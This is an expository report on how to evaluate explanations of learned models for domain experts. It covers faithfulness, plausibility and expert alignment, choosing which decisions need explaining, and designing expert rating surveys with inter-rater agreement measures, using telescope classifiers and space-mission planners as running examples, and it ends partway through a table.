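# Judging Explanations of a Learned Model for Domain Experts: Comprehension Studies, Coverage and Template Accuracy

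## What an explanation is and what can be judged about it

In machine learning, an explanation is information about why a model produced a particular output. It may be a list of the measurements that most influenced the output, a rule, a template sentence with its blanks filled in, or a paragraph of prose. An explanation for a specialist, such as an astronomer or a physician, also has to withstand expert scrutiny. Researchers judge explanations by asking experts for their opinion, by testing what experts can do with them, or by computing a score without human participants. These methods measure different things, so their results can disagree.

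A learned model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has set by fitting past data. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) argue that such a model differs from a classical scientific one only in size. Newton's law of gravity has a single free parameter, while a neural network may have millions. A decision is the model's output for one input, such as the label "artefact" for one telescope image.

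Telescope images serve as a running example. Astronomers who search for supernovae and other short-lived events photograph the same patch of sky repeatedly, subtract an older reference image from each new one, and examine what remains. Much of it consists of artefacts, such as cosmic-ray streaks, diffraction spikes from bright stars, and black-and-white pairs of blobs caused by slight misalignment. Survey teams therefore train a neural network to separate real sources from artefacts. *Transfer learning for transient search with small-field optical survey telescopes* (2026) describes one that receives three cutouts of 63 by 63 pixels, taken from the new image, the reference and the difference. Such networks commonly exceed 98% accuracy, according to *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* (Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues, 2025), but they often return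 only a single number.

The number of alerts is about to grow. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began its ten-year survey in June 2026, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026). It produces up to seven million alerts a night, according to Space Daily's *A camera the size of a small car* (2026), so astronomers will have to accept nearly all of the labels without checking them.

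### Forms of explanation

Suppose the classifier labels a candidate an artefact. The astronomer might receive any of these:

- **A feature list:** "elongation of the source 0.6; no source in the reference image 0.3; brightness 0.1".
- **A rule:** "if the source is more than three times as long as it is wide, label it an artefact".
- **A filled-in template**, with the slots in italics: "Labelled *artefact* because the source in the *new image* is *elongated*".
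- **Free text:** "The source is a sharp streak of bright pixels with nothing at the same place in the reference image, so it is probably a cosmic ray."

The numbers in a feature list come from a separate calculation. Some methods delete or mask a piece of the input and measure how much the output changes. Others compute how steeply the output changes with each input value. For images, the result is usually a heat map over the pixels. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that scoring pieces one at a time misses evidence that counts only in combination. A bright spot in the new image, for example, means little until one knows that the reference image has none.

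Increasingly, the model that makes the decision also writes the free-text explanation. Stoppa and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 15 worked examples per telescope, and it returned a label and a description for each candidate. Its labels were 93% accurate on average. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test for language models that can read images, also requires a scientific rationale with every label. Some models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Gambhir and colleagues warn that these steps do not necessarily match the model's underlying computation.

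### Five properties that come apart

Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader understands the explanation. In the research seminar report *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) distinguish perceived understanding, which a questionnaire can record, from actual understanding, which requires a test.

An explanation is faithful if it gives the considerations that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation loses something by simplifying the model. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) specifies that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

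Expert alignment is whether the explanation uses evidence and concepts that specialists consider relevant. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *T-FIX* with two models that both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One explanation cites a temperature of 102°F and a raised heart rate, which clinicians would prioritise, while the other cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which they would not. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps the reader do something, such as catch a wrong label.

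An invented case shows how much these can differ. A classifier also receives each candidate's position on the detector and, through an accident of training, relies only on that. It labels everything within 20 pixels of the edge an artefact. When a cosmic-ray streak lands near the edge, the classifier correctly labels it an artefact.

| What the astronomer sees | The one property it has | Why it lacks the others |
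|---|---|---|
| "The telescope took this image on a Tuesday." | Comprehensibility | Anyone can follow it, but it is false as an account of the classifier, convinces nobody, and helps with nothing. |
| A printout of every multiplication inside the network | Faithfulness | It is exact and unreadable. |
| "The ensemble posterior clears the calibrated artefact threshold." | Plausibility | It sounds authoritative, but it names no evidence, and the astronomer could not say what follows from it. |
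| "ELG 7.2 / REF 0", with no key | Expert alignment | Elongation and an empty reference image are the right evidence, but the reader cannot decode them and the classifier used neither. |
| A pattern of random dots that happens to be denser when the label is wrong | Usefulness | An astronomer who notices the pattern will catch errors, though the dots contain no reason at all. |

The last row adapts a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg in which a text classifier highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights help users make better decisions, but every one misrepresents what the model did. Better user performance is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

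People also cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe the practical problem in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on automatic metrics. If a heat-map highlights empty sky, the model may have relied on empty sky or the map may be wrong, and finding out which requires experimenting on the model. In the invented case, if we paint out the streak and run the classifier again, the label stays "artefact", but if we move the streak to the middle of the detector, the label changes to "real". An explanation that named the streak was therefore unfaithful, even if it looked sensible.

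The literature uses these terms less consistently than this report does. Timo Speith, in a talk that Stumpf and colleagues summarise, counted nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations across 160 publications. Sun treats being understandable as part of plausibility, while Dembinsky and colleagues define plausibility as agreement with human expectations, which would include much of expert alignment. "Coverage" has several meanings and "template accuracy" has no settled definition, so this report defines both later, when it discusses the measurements.

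In physics, Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability, which concerns a model's structure, from explainability, which concerns its scientific content. A model is interpretable if a person can understand, at least roughly, how its output arises from its inputs and parameters, and explainable if a person can connect that structure to existing knowledge of the field. The standard formulas for how density falls off inside a dark matter halo are interpretable because they have a few parameters with known effects, but nobody can fully explain why halos take that shape. Explainability in this sense is close to expert alignment, but it is a property of the model, whereas a text can be expert-aligned even when it misdescribes what the model did.

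### Checking a result and understanding it

In another talk from the same seminar, Peter Clark defined explanations as well-founded arguments for why a conclusion is valid. An explanation in this sense need not reflect how the model reached its conclusion, but it is enough for some purposes.

Suppose the classifier that uses only distance from the edge is given 100 candidates near the edge, of which 95 are artefacts and five are supernovae. It labels all 100 as artefacts. For each of the 95 actual artefacts, a text generator correctly points out the visible flaw, such as a streak or a diffraction spike. An astronomer can compare each sentence with its image and confirm the label in seconds. The explanations help the astronomer check the labels, even though all 95 are unfaithful because the classifier did not use the flaws they describe.

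If the same astronomer is then asked what the classifier will do with a round, clean source near the edge, she will predict "real", because the 95 sentences she has read were about streaks and spikes. She will be wrong about all five supernovae, so checking 95 results has not given her an understanding of the model.

An astronomer can check a result if the explanation's claims are true of the image and relevant to the question, but to understand how the model reached that result she needs an explanation that is faithful to the model and that she can follow. Which kind she needs depends largely on how many candidates there are. If she looks at every candidate, she will see that the five supernovae show no flaw and will correct the labels herself. With millions of alerts a night she will not look, and she would know to distrust the model near the edge only if she understood how it behaves.

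### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, astronomers vet candidates with and without explanations, and the experimenter counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task.

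In *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified task, often so that laypeople can take part. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what change to the input would change the output.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal quantity, such as the number of features in a list, as a proxy for quality, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, but they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

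Proxy metrics, which a computer calculates in place of a human judgment, belong to the functional level. Comprehension tests, in which people use explanations to answer questions with right answers, usually belong to the human-grounded level, but they belong to the application-grounded level when the questions are ones experts answer in their actual work. Rating surveys are harder to classify, but they are human-grounded even when every participant is an expert. A panel of astronomers who score explanations of genuine candidates has the right people and the right data, but scoring explanations is not part of an astronomer's job. Such a survey most resembles asking people to choose between two explanations, which Doshi-Velez and Kim describe as a basic test of face validity made quantitative.

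Evaluation becomes less expensive from the first level to the last, and most published work involves no people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search, of which they identified 128 (0.7%) that reported testing their method on people. They searched only titles and abstracts for human studies, so they will have missed some, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. In many of the 128, researchers did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable.

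### Scientists as readers

A scientist can compare an explanation with the data and with what the field already knows, while a rejected loan applicant has little to compare it with. Havaldar and colleagues argue that experts need reasoning they can verify in this way. But Gambhir and colleagues note that if a model relies on the features physicists expected, this shows that it agrees with prior expectations, not that it is correct. Experts can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation method. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which specialists were vastly overconfident about methods they had helped design.

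Experts are also few and busy. Havaldar and colleagues mention one study in which seven physicians annotated just 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses, and another that took four weeks of interviews with 11 astronomers. Suh and colleagues found several evaluations with only two or three domain experts. The time an expert will give to a single explanation depends on the work. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a bedside decision, which leaves little time, with the analysis of a large scientific dataset, where the researcher may spend hours or days on the model's output.

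Scientists may also want to learn something new from the model, and in that case expert alignment can mislead. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a physicist before the 1920s who runs a formula-finding program on gravitational data and gets V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³. The first term is Newton's, but the second is unfamiliar, and the physicist must decide whether the program's preference for simple formulas is badly tuned, whether the model deserves less trust, or whether Newton's theory is incomplete. The second term would have lowered a score based on the expert criteria of the day.

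Such cases remain rare. Gambhir and colleagues credit explainable models with new results about cosmic structure, including a way for surveys of galaxy clusters to calibrate themselves. As of June 2026, they answer "not yet" to the question of whether explainable AI has itself explained anything new in particle physics. They advise physicists to decide, before looking at an explanation, which surprises would count as a bug, which as a failure of the model and which as a discovery, much as experimenters blind their analyses.

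## Deciding which of the model's decisions need explaining

Before reading any explanations, evaluators have to choose which of the model's decisions need one, since nobody can read an explanation for every alert and most would not be worth reading. The first task is to write down who will use the explanations, what those people will do with them, and which decisions matter for that use.

### Users and uses

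People have different questions about the same model, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes for weather and climate models. Developers look for flaws left by training, while forecasters test whether the model's behaviour is physically plausible. A farmer deciding when to plant may need one forecast explained, and a government setting water policy may need to understand how the model behaves overall.

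*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes an example user by her context, expertise and goal. She is a clinician who must respond quickly to an alert about a high-risk patient. She knows medicine well but has little knowledge of machine learning, and she wants to understand the prediction well enough to decide whether to intervene. This description may still be too coarse, since a senior cardiologist and an overworked resident differ in how much time they have and how far they trust automation. It also leaves out the patient, whom the decision affects most.

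The goal of an explanation should specify what the reader might do differently. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats an explanation as extra information for a person who already has the case and the model's prediction, and judges it by the decision task it is meant to improve. For example, an astronomer on the night shift might have to decide whether to use an hour on a larger telescope to observe a candidate. She needs an explanation only if it could change what she does. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes the same detour around construction every day. Its passenger no longer needs to hear why, although an engineer checking the route planner still might.

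### The cost of an error

The most obvious reason to explain a decision is that getting it wrong would do serious harm. For a classifier, the evaluator can ask users to rate how bad each kind of error is, then multiply that rating by the error's probability to get an expected loss. Suppose astronomers consider a missed supernova 50 times as bad as an hour wasted on an artefact. A candidate labelled "artefact" with a 4% chance of being real then has an expected loss of 0.04 × 50 = 2. A candidate labelled "real" with a 40% chance of being an artefact has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the first decision matters five times as much, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

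The calculation is harder for a system that makes a long series of decisions, because a bad choice may cost nothing until much later. Reinforcement learning trains such systems, called agents, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many agents keep an estimate, the Q-value Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation, or state, s. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used these estimates to pick the moments worth showing to a person. They score the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

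I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

A turn in a city scores low if the next turn would do almost as well, while deciding whether to leave a highway scores high because missing the exit causes a long delay. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, keeps the highest-scoring states, and shows each in a short clip that includes the moments before and after it.

Here are invented Q-values for an agent that schedules a telescope:

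| State | Observe A | Observe B | Wait | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is a new supernova about to set | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| A and B are similar galaxies, visible all night | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B is next to the rising Sun | 9.0 | −20 | 8.9 | 29 | 0.1 |

The last state gets the highest importance score only because one action, which no competent agent would consider, would ruin the camera. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, which gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead uses the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, which ranks the supernova first.

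Amir and Amir tested their clips on 40 people, who watched Pacman agents trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games and chose which of two should play on their behalf. Participants chose the better agent more often from these clips than from clips of the agent's first moves. The advantage over randomly chosen clips was significant only for the 400-game and 2,000-game pair, but in a second experiment with 48 people it held for all three pairs. These results support using the score to help people choose between agents. They give weaker support for using it to find an agent's limits because, as *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, the moments with the largest gaps tend to show an agent's best performance.

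A more serious problem is that the score relies on the agent's own estimates. Suppose the telescope agent trained only on targets high in the sky and estimates 5.2, 5.0 and 5.1 for the setting supernova instead of 10, 4 and 3. The importance falls from 7 to 0.2, so the state drops out of the summary and the astronomers never see how the agent handles setting supernovae. *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) shows the same pattern in an inventory problem, where the estimates were accurate in states the agent had explored and unreliable elsewhere.

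*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measured how often such estimates put two actions in the right order. The learned estimator was right on 57% of 195 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right on 71% of the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps and 53% of the half with the smallest. The true order was estimated from only three trial runs per action, so these figures may be somewhat low. Still, a large gap is some evidence that a choice matters, but a small one is almost no evidence that the choice is unimportant.

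With a simulator, the evaluator can measure directly how much reward the agent loses by acting differently. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the agent's next few actions with random ones, run the simulation many times and record the average loss of reward. In the supernova state, one random action earns (10 + 4 + 3)/3 ≈ 5.7 on average, so the loss is about 4.3. Running these simulations is too slow to do live, so they use the results to calibrate a faster score. From that score they estimate the safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent could take before the loss passes a set limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. Flagging only those moments would catch many of the losses with little review, but would miss more than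 half.

Even a correct estimate of the harm from choosing wrongly is a poor guide on its own, because in many decisions where that harm is large, the right choice is obvious. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), high-scoring Pacman states included those where Pacman stands next to food. Moving away would be harmful, but the decision to eat the food needs no explanation.

### Close calls and rare cases

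A close call is a decision the model nearly made differently. For a classifier, the evaluator can take the labels whose probability is near the threshold. For an agent, a common measure is the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p. With two possible actions, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and about 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 99%. *CARL* (2025), a method for training agents, relies on the finding that entropy is clearly higher in the states that matter most to the outcome.

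But a choice can also be close because it doesn't matter which option the model picks, as with the two similar galaxies. And a list of close calls leaves out confident mistakes. For example, the classifier that uses only distance from the detector's edge might give all five supernovae near the edge a 99% chance of being artefacts.

To find rare cases, the evaluator defines what makes inputs "similar", then counts how often similar inputs occur in past data or in simulation. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) shows why rare cases can matter. Six people, two of them from the research team, rehearsed planning for an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. In about 2% of 10,000 simulated outcomes, the spacecraft observed every plume the scientists wanted to see. The planning tools showed this only at a late stage, and one scientist said a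 team could spend a month arguing over which plume to give up before learning that it might observe them all.

If decisions are selected only for rarity, the list fills up with satellite trails and corrupted image files. It also misses errors on ordinary candidates, where a 1% error rate on a million candidates means 10,000 wrong labels. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each state is, so that they don't give single events too much weight.

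### Disagreement and mistakes

To find out where experts disagree with the model, the evaluator should have them label a random sample before they see the model's labels, which may sway their answers. If experts are scarce, a second model can narrow the search. *I Don't Think So* selects states in which two agents would act differently. This finds contested decisions with little effort but doesn't show which agent is right.

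Disagreement does not prove that the model is wrong. A list of disagreements would also leave out all 95 correct labels near the detector's edge, even though they depend on the same faulty rule as the five errors.

The model's mistakes are hard to collect because the correct labels become known only later, and only for some cases. Astronomers, for example, confirm a supernova by taking its spectrum, and they mostly take spectra of candidates that the classifier labelled "real". Their records will therefore contain many false alarms and few missed supernovae, unless they also follow up a random sample of rejected candidates.

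Showing failures helps people judge a model. In Amir and Amir's second experiment, people comparing the two weakest agents often mentioned a clip in which the 200-game agent was caught by a ghost. But someone who sees only mistakes cannot tell when the model is reliable.

### Why an activity was left out

In space-mission planning, users often ask why the planner left something out. When the planner puts an activity in the wrong place, they can usually see which constraint is missing, but when it omits an activity, they have much less information to work from.

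None of the three planners discussed below is learned. The Mars rover's scheduler follows hand-written rules, the satellite planner uses a constraint solver, and the lunar-rover planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of a route. The only learned component is the language model that explains the lunar routes. The planners are still useful examples because their constraints are recorded, so an evaluator can check an explanation against them. With a learned planner, the evaluator would have to experiment on the model, as with the painted-out streak.

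NASA's Perseverance rover has a scheduler on the ground, called Copilot, that places activities in order of priority and never moves them afterwards. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, the tool that explains Copilot's schedules. Users see timelines of the activities that Copilot has scheduled, has yet to schedule and couldn't schedule, along with energy use and peak power. Clicking on an activity it couldn't schedule brings up the schedule as it stood when Copilot tried to place that activity, the times that each constraint allowed, and a note on the cause. In one example, the cause is that no earlier activity leaves the drill stowed, which the activity requires.

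To find the cause, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler on shorter versions of the priority list until it finds the earliest point where the activity no longer fits. It then looks for the smallest set of constraints that leaves no possible time, trying them singly, then in pairs, then in threes. For example, an activity may have to start before noon and also follow a drive that ends at one o'clock. Each constraint allows some times, but the two together allow none. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never found a smallest set with more than three constraints.

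If the problem is energy, Crosscheck lists every earlier activity by how much energy it used. The list can include activities that ran before the battery was last full, which cannot have contributed to the shortage. Moving them would not relieve it. Agrawal and colleagues planned to correct this.

They also report that, in weekly test sessions, science planners could usually tell from the notes what to change, although terms such as "valid interval" were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background. They give no success rate. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that Crosscheck was in daily use by March 2021, and *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) still lists it among the mission's tools. One lesson in the 2025 paper is that extra capabilities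 can make software worse if they add to the operators' mental load.

Since October 2023, the rover has also rescheduled its own activities. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports an average of 16 revisions a day over more than 700 Martian days, or more than 11,000 in total. Operators could not study an explanation of each revision, so they too need a basis for choosing which ones to have explained.

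### Certificates for satellite plans

*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) studies satellites that photograph the Earth on request and must later send each image to a ground station. Khan, of the company Serana AI, describes three ways a separate program can fail when it explains a rejected request by inspecting the finished schedule. It may cite a factor that was not decisive, name only some of the constraints that are jointly necessary, or give a different explanation when the solver is rerun with a different random seed.

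Khan's alternative is a certificate, a set of constraints taken from the planning model itself. The method forces the rejected request into the plan. If no valid schedule exists, it removes the constraints one at a time and puts one back only if the plan becomes possible without it. The remaining constraints together rule out the request, and each is necessary, so the certificate omits factors that were not decisive and keeps every part of a joint cause. It also does not depend on the path the solver took to its schedule. If a valid schedule does exist, the certificate lists the requests that the rejected one would displace and the value that the mission would lose.

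Khan tested this on three satellites, ten requests and a single ground station in Svalbard. Two of the satellites never pass within reach of the station. The third does, but it has only 1.6 GB of free storage, and each image needs 1.8 GB. The planner accepted one request, dropped two in favour of more valuable ones, and found seven impossible.

The certificates for those seven listed 15 constraints, and all 15 passed Khan's checks. Changing the plan as each certificate indicated made all seven requests possible, and the certificates were identical across eight random seeds. For comparison, Khan built a program that inspects the schedule and reports what blocks the most promising satellite pass. For two of the seven requests, it reported the missing ground-station contact, but full storage would also have blocked them, so an operator might have paid for an extra contact without making the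 request possible.

Three other requests had two possible routes, one blocked by the missing contact and the other by full storage. The comparison program reported only the missing contact each time. Khan warns that such incomplete explanations lead to corrections that have no effect, but here removing either obstacle would have been enough. The operator would have found a working solution without learning of the other, possibly easier one. Omissions like this are failures of recall, which is measured separately.

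The test is small, and Khan designed it to make these constraints interact. It treats the certificates as the correct answers when scoring the comparison program. Khan did not rerun that program with different seeds, so the results do not show that its explanations are unstable. No operators took part. Computing certificates for 200 requests took 14 minutes in total, which is another reason to decide in advance which rejections need one.

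### An assistant for lunar routes

*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer a science team's questions about a lunar rover's planned route. The rover must drill at three sites and reach its goal within 24 hours. The language model looks up documents and reruns the planner under new conditions, so it can answer "why not this order?" by trying that order. In one check, the original route took 20.15 hours and a different drilling order took 24.45 hours, over the limit.

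Ho and colleagues wrote 115 questions and put each one four times to four versions of the assistant. Their main score, faithfulness, is the share of factual claims that the planner's data and the assistant's tools support. The language model alone scored 26.7%. Written instructions raised this to 56.1%, planning tools to 72.6%, and document search to 90.9%. But the full version called all the expected tools with the right settings on only 46.8% of questions.

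A second language model scored the answers. To choose it, Ho and colleagues labelled 50 answers themselves and measured each candidate's agreement with their labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They used Claude Opus 4.8, which reached 0.621, just above their threshold of 0.6, while GPT-5.4 scored −0.095. No science team tried the assistant.

A correct statement about spare time counts in the assistant's favour even if spare time played no part in the planner's choice, so this score does not measure faithfulness in the sense used earlier. The assistant was also least consistent on questions about reasons. When asked in different words how the planner weighs ice concentration against uncertainty, it sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes wrongly described uncertainty as a tiebreaker. Most of the 115 questions were about alternative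 plans, feasibility and facts to look up. More questions about reasons would probably have lowered the 90.9%, so the result depends on the choice of questions as well as on the quality of the assistant.

### What to write down before measuring

Since each ground misses something, an evaluator should combine several and add a random sample of the remaining decisions. The random sample gives the evaluator the best chance of noticing a problem like the edge rule, where the model is confident and the experts usually agree with it.

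The evaluator then gives each class of decisions a weight. People with different interests will choose different weights. In the rehearsal that Castano and colleagues ran, adding one observation cut a second observation's chance of happening from nearly 100% to 70%. The scientist who wanted the second observation felt that the change had compromised it. That scientist would probably give more weight to explaining the change than the colleague who gained from it would. The record should therefore include who set the weights and whom they left out.

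For the telescope classifier, the completed list might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Users | Astronomers on the night shift, who know supernovae but not neural networks and have about a minute per candidate |
| Use | Deciding whether to overrule an "artefact" label before the source fades |
| Decision classes | A: "artefact" labels with an expected cost above 1. B: labels that an astronomer disputed in a blind check. C: kinds of source with fewer than ten past examples. D: a random sample of the rest. A decision that fits several classes goes into the one with the highest weight. |
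| Weights | A 5, B 3, C 2, D 1, for use in weighted coverage |
| Who set the weights | Four astronomers and one developer, before any of them had seen an explanation. They did not consult the outside groups that use the supernova catalogue. |

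## Asking experts to rate explanations

Once the evaluator has chosen the decisions, the quickest way to judge the explanations is to ask experts for their opinions. In a rating survey, each expert sees the input, the model's decision and the explanation, and scores the explanation on a scale. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral (2023), in *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI*, distinguish this from forced choice, where the expert picks the best of several explanations for the same decision. Forced choice works well for comparing two methods, but the best explanation may still be poor, so an evaluator who wants to know whether explanations are good enough needs ratings.

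### Designing the survey

A random sample of cases gives a fair overall average, but it may contain very few of the decisions that matter most. In the study by Stoppa and colleagues, Gemini labelled 93.4% of candidates from the MeerLICHT telescope correctly, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 13 wrong labels. Based on Gemini's precision and recall, about 12 of those would be artefacts labelled "real". Only one would be a real source that Gemini rejected, so astronomers who rated the sample would learn almost nothing about how Gemini explains missing a real source such as a supernova.

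The evaluator can instead draw a fixed number of cases from each decision class, report the average rating for each, and weight those averages by how common the classes are. Suppose 93.4% of labels are correct, and explanations average 4.6 out of 5 for correct labels and 2.5 for wrong ones. The overall average is 0.934 × 4.6 + 0.066 × 2.5 ≈ 4.5, which hides the low score for wrong labels.

Each item in the survey should cover one property. For the telescope classifier, astronomers might rate how far they agree with these statements:

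- **Clarity:** "I can tell which feature of which image each sentence refers to."
- **Correctness:** "Everything the explanation states about the images is true."
- **Completeness:** "The explanation mentions every visible feature that bears on the label."

The sentence "The source is elongated" could score 5 for clarity and correctness but 2 for completeness, because it leaves out the empty reference image. If the survey covered clarity and completeness in a single item, the astronomer would have to give a 3 or 4, and nobody could tell what was wrong. Each point on the scale also needs a description, because otherwise astronomers will give different scores for the same judgment.

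Completeness is the hardest of the three to rate by impression. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues) cites research in which people preferred complex explanations that named several causes, so raters may reward length. A checklist of the features experts expect would give raters a firmer basis for judging completeness.

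Survey items should be tested by people who didn't write them, because the writers already know what they meant. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (2026), a team condensed 43 criteria into 12 items, then had five physicians who had not helped develop the items rate 20 documents.

Raters should not know which system wrote an explanation, or whether a person did, because a reputation can raise or lower a score. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (2026), nine physicians rated hospital discharge notes without knowing which model or instructions had produced them. Even without names, raters may recognise a system by its style, such as always writing in numbered steps. The evaluator can put all the explanations into the same layout and, at the end, ask the raters to guess which system wrote each one. If four systems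 wrote equal numbers of the explanations, raters who guess right much more than 25% of the time were not effectively blinded.

Raters also need to practice on cases outside the sample and then discuss where their scores differed. Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, where seven hospital residents rated a language model's summaries of phone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. The residents rated whether each summary was "free from hallucination", which the researchers defined as containing only what a rater could verify in the recording. In one call, the doctors mentioned cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the model added "hepatic encephalopathy", a brain disorder that liver disease can cause. Raters marked such inferences as hallucinations,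 although they often considered them clinically reasonable. The researchers had tried out the survey on three calls beforehand, but this evidently did not expose the problem. They now suggest separate items for fabrication and valid inference.

Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral advise researchers to state their hypotheses, register the analysis plan and obtain ethics approval before collecting any ratings. The plan should include the score that would count as good enough. Otherwise almost any average above the middle of the scale can be called a success.

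### Measuring agreement between raters

If two experts give the same explanation very different scores, their average is a poor measure of the explanation's quality. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of ratings that match exactly, but it can be misleading when nearly all scores are high.

Suppose two astronomers each judge whether 100 explanations are correct. Both answer "correct" for 88 and "incorrect" for two, and they disagree about the other ten, five in each direction. They agree on 90%. But each answers "correct" 93% of the time, so they would agree on 0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 87% even if they gave their answers at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

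κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23, which is low. Of the 12 explanations that at least one astronomer doubted, only two were doubted by both. For scales with more than two points, researchers often use weighted kappa, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

The residents' ratings of phone-call summaries follow the same pattern. Two residents rated each of 31 summaries on eight items, and the average score was 4.6 out of 5. Their scores matched exactly in 153 of 248 pairs, or 62%, but the average weighted kappa was only 0.19. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that the low agreement may be due to too little rater training, unclear definitions, or a questionnaire that didn't suit the task.

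Disagreement can also mean that one rater is more careful than the rest. One resident rated all five of the summaries with the worst agreement, gave the lower average in four of them, and wrote thorough comments about missing information and wrong timings. Discarding this resident's responses would have raised agreement but lost some of the most useful criticism in the survey.

Some researchers count scores within one point of each other as agreement. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), physicians matched exactly on 26% to 47% of ratings, depending on the item, and came within one point on 63% to 88%. If every rating is a 4 or a 5, all pairs count as agreement under the looser definition.

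The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical scales and any number of raters. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the explanations rather than between the raters. If the explanations contribute a variance of 0.6 and the raters 0.2, the ICC is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the explanations are similar in quality and contribute only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.33, even though the raters are just as consistent. A low ICC, like a low kappa, can therefore mean either that the raters are unreliable or that the explanations differ little, so the evaluator should publish the distribution of scores alongside it.

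The ICC also has two versions, one for the reliability of a single rater and one for the average of the whole panel. When agreement is positive, the average is always more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. In *A two-stage workflow for vitiligo diagnosis* (2026), three specialists scored 30 model-written reports, and the single-rater ICC for the plausibility of alternative diagnoses was 0.74. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026), three reviewers' ratings of clarity also had an ICC of 0.74, but this was for their average and corresponds to just under 0.5 for a single reviewer. The same reviewers reached 0.96 on accuracy, perhaps because they could check accuracy against a written guideline.

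The evaluator should report agreement for each item, because it can vary widely between items. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent* (2026), the ICC for three raters ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 across 13 items, and four items fell below the 0.70 threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

### The astronomers' survey

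Stoppa and colleagues recruited 12 professional astronomers to rate Gemini's descriptions on Zooniverse, a website for research that relies on volunteers. They chose 200 MeerLICHT candidates at random, and the astronomers compared each description with the new, reference and difference images. They scored its "coherence" from 0 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | A complete hallucination |
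| 1 | Mostly incorrect |
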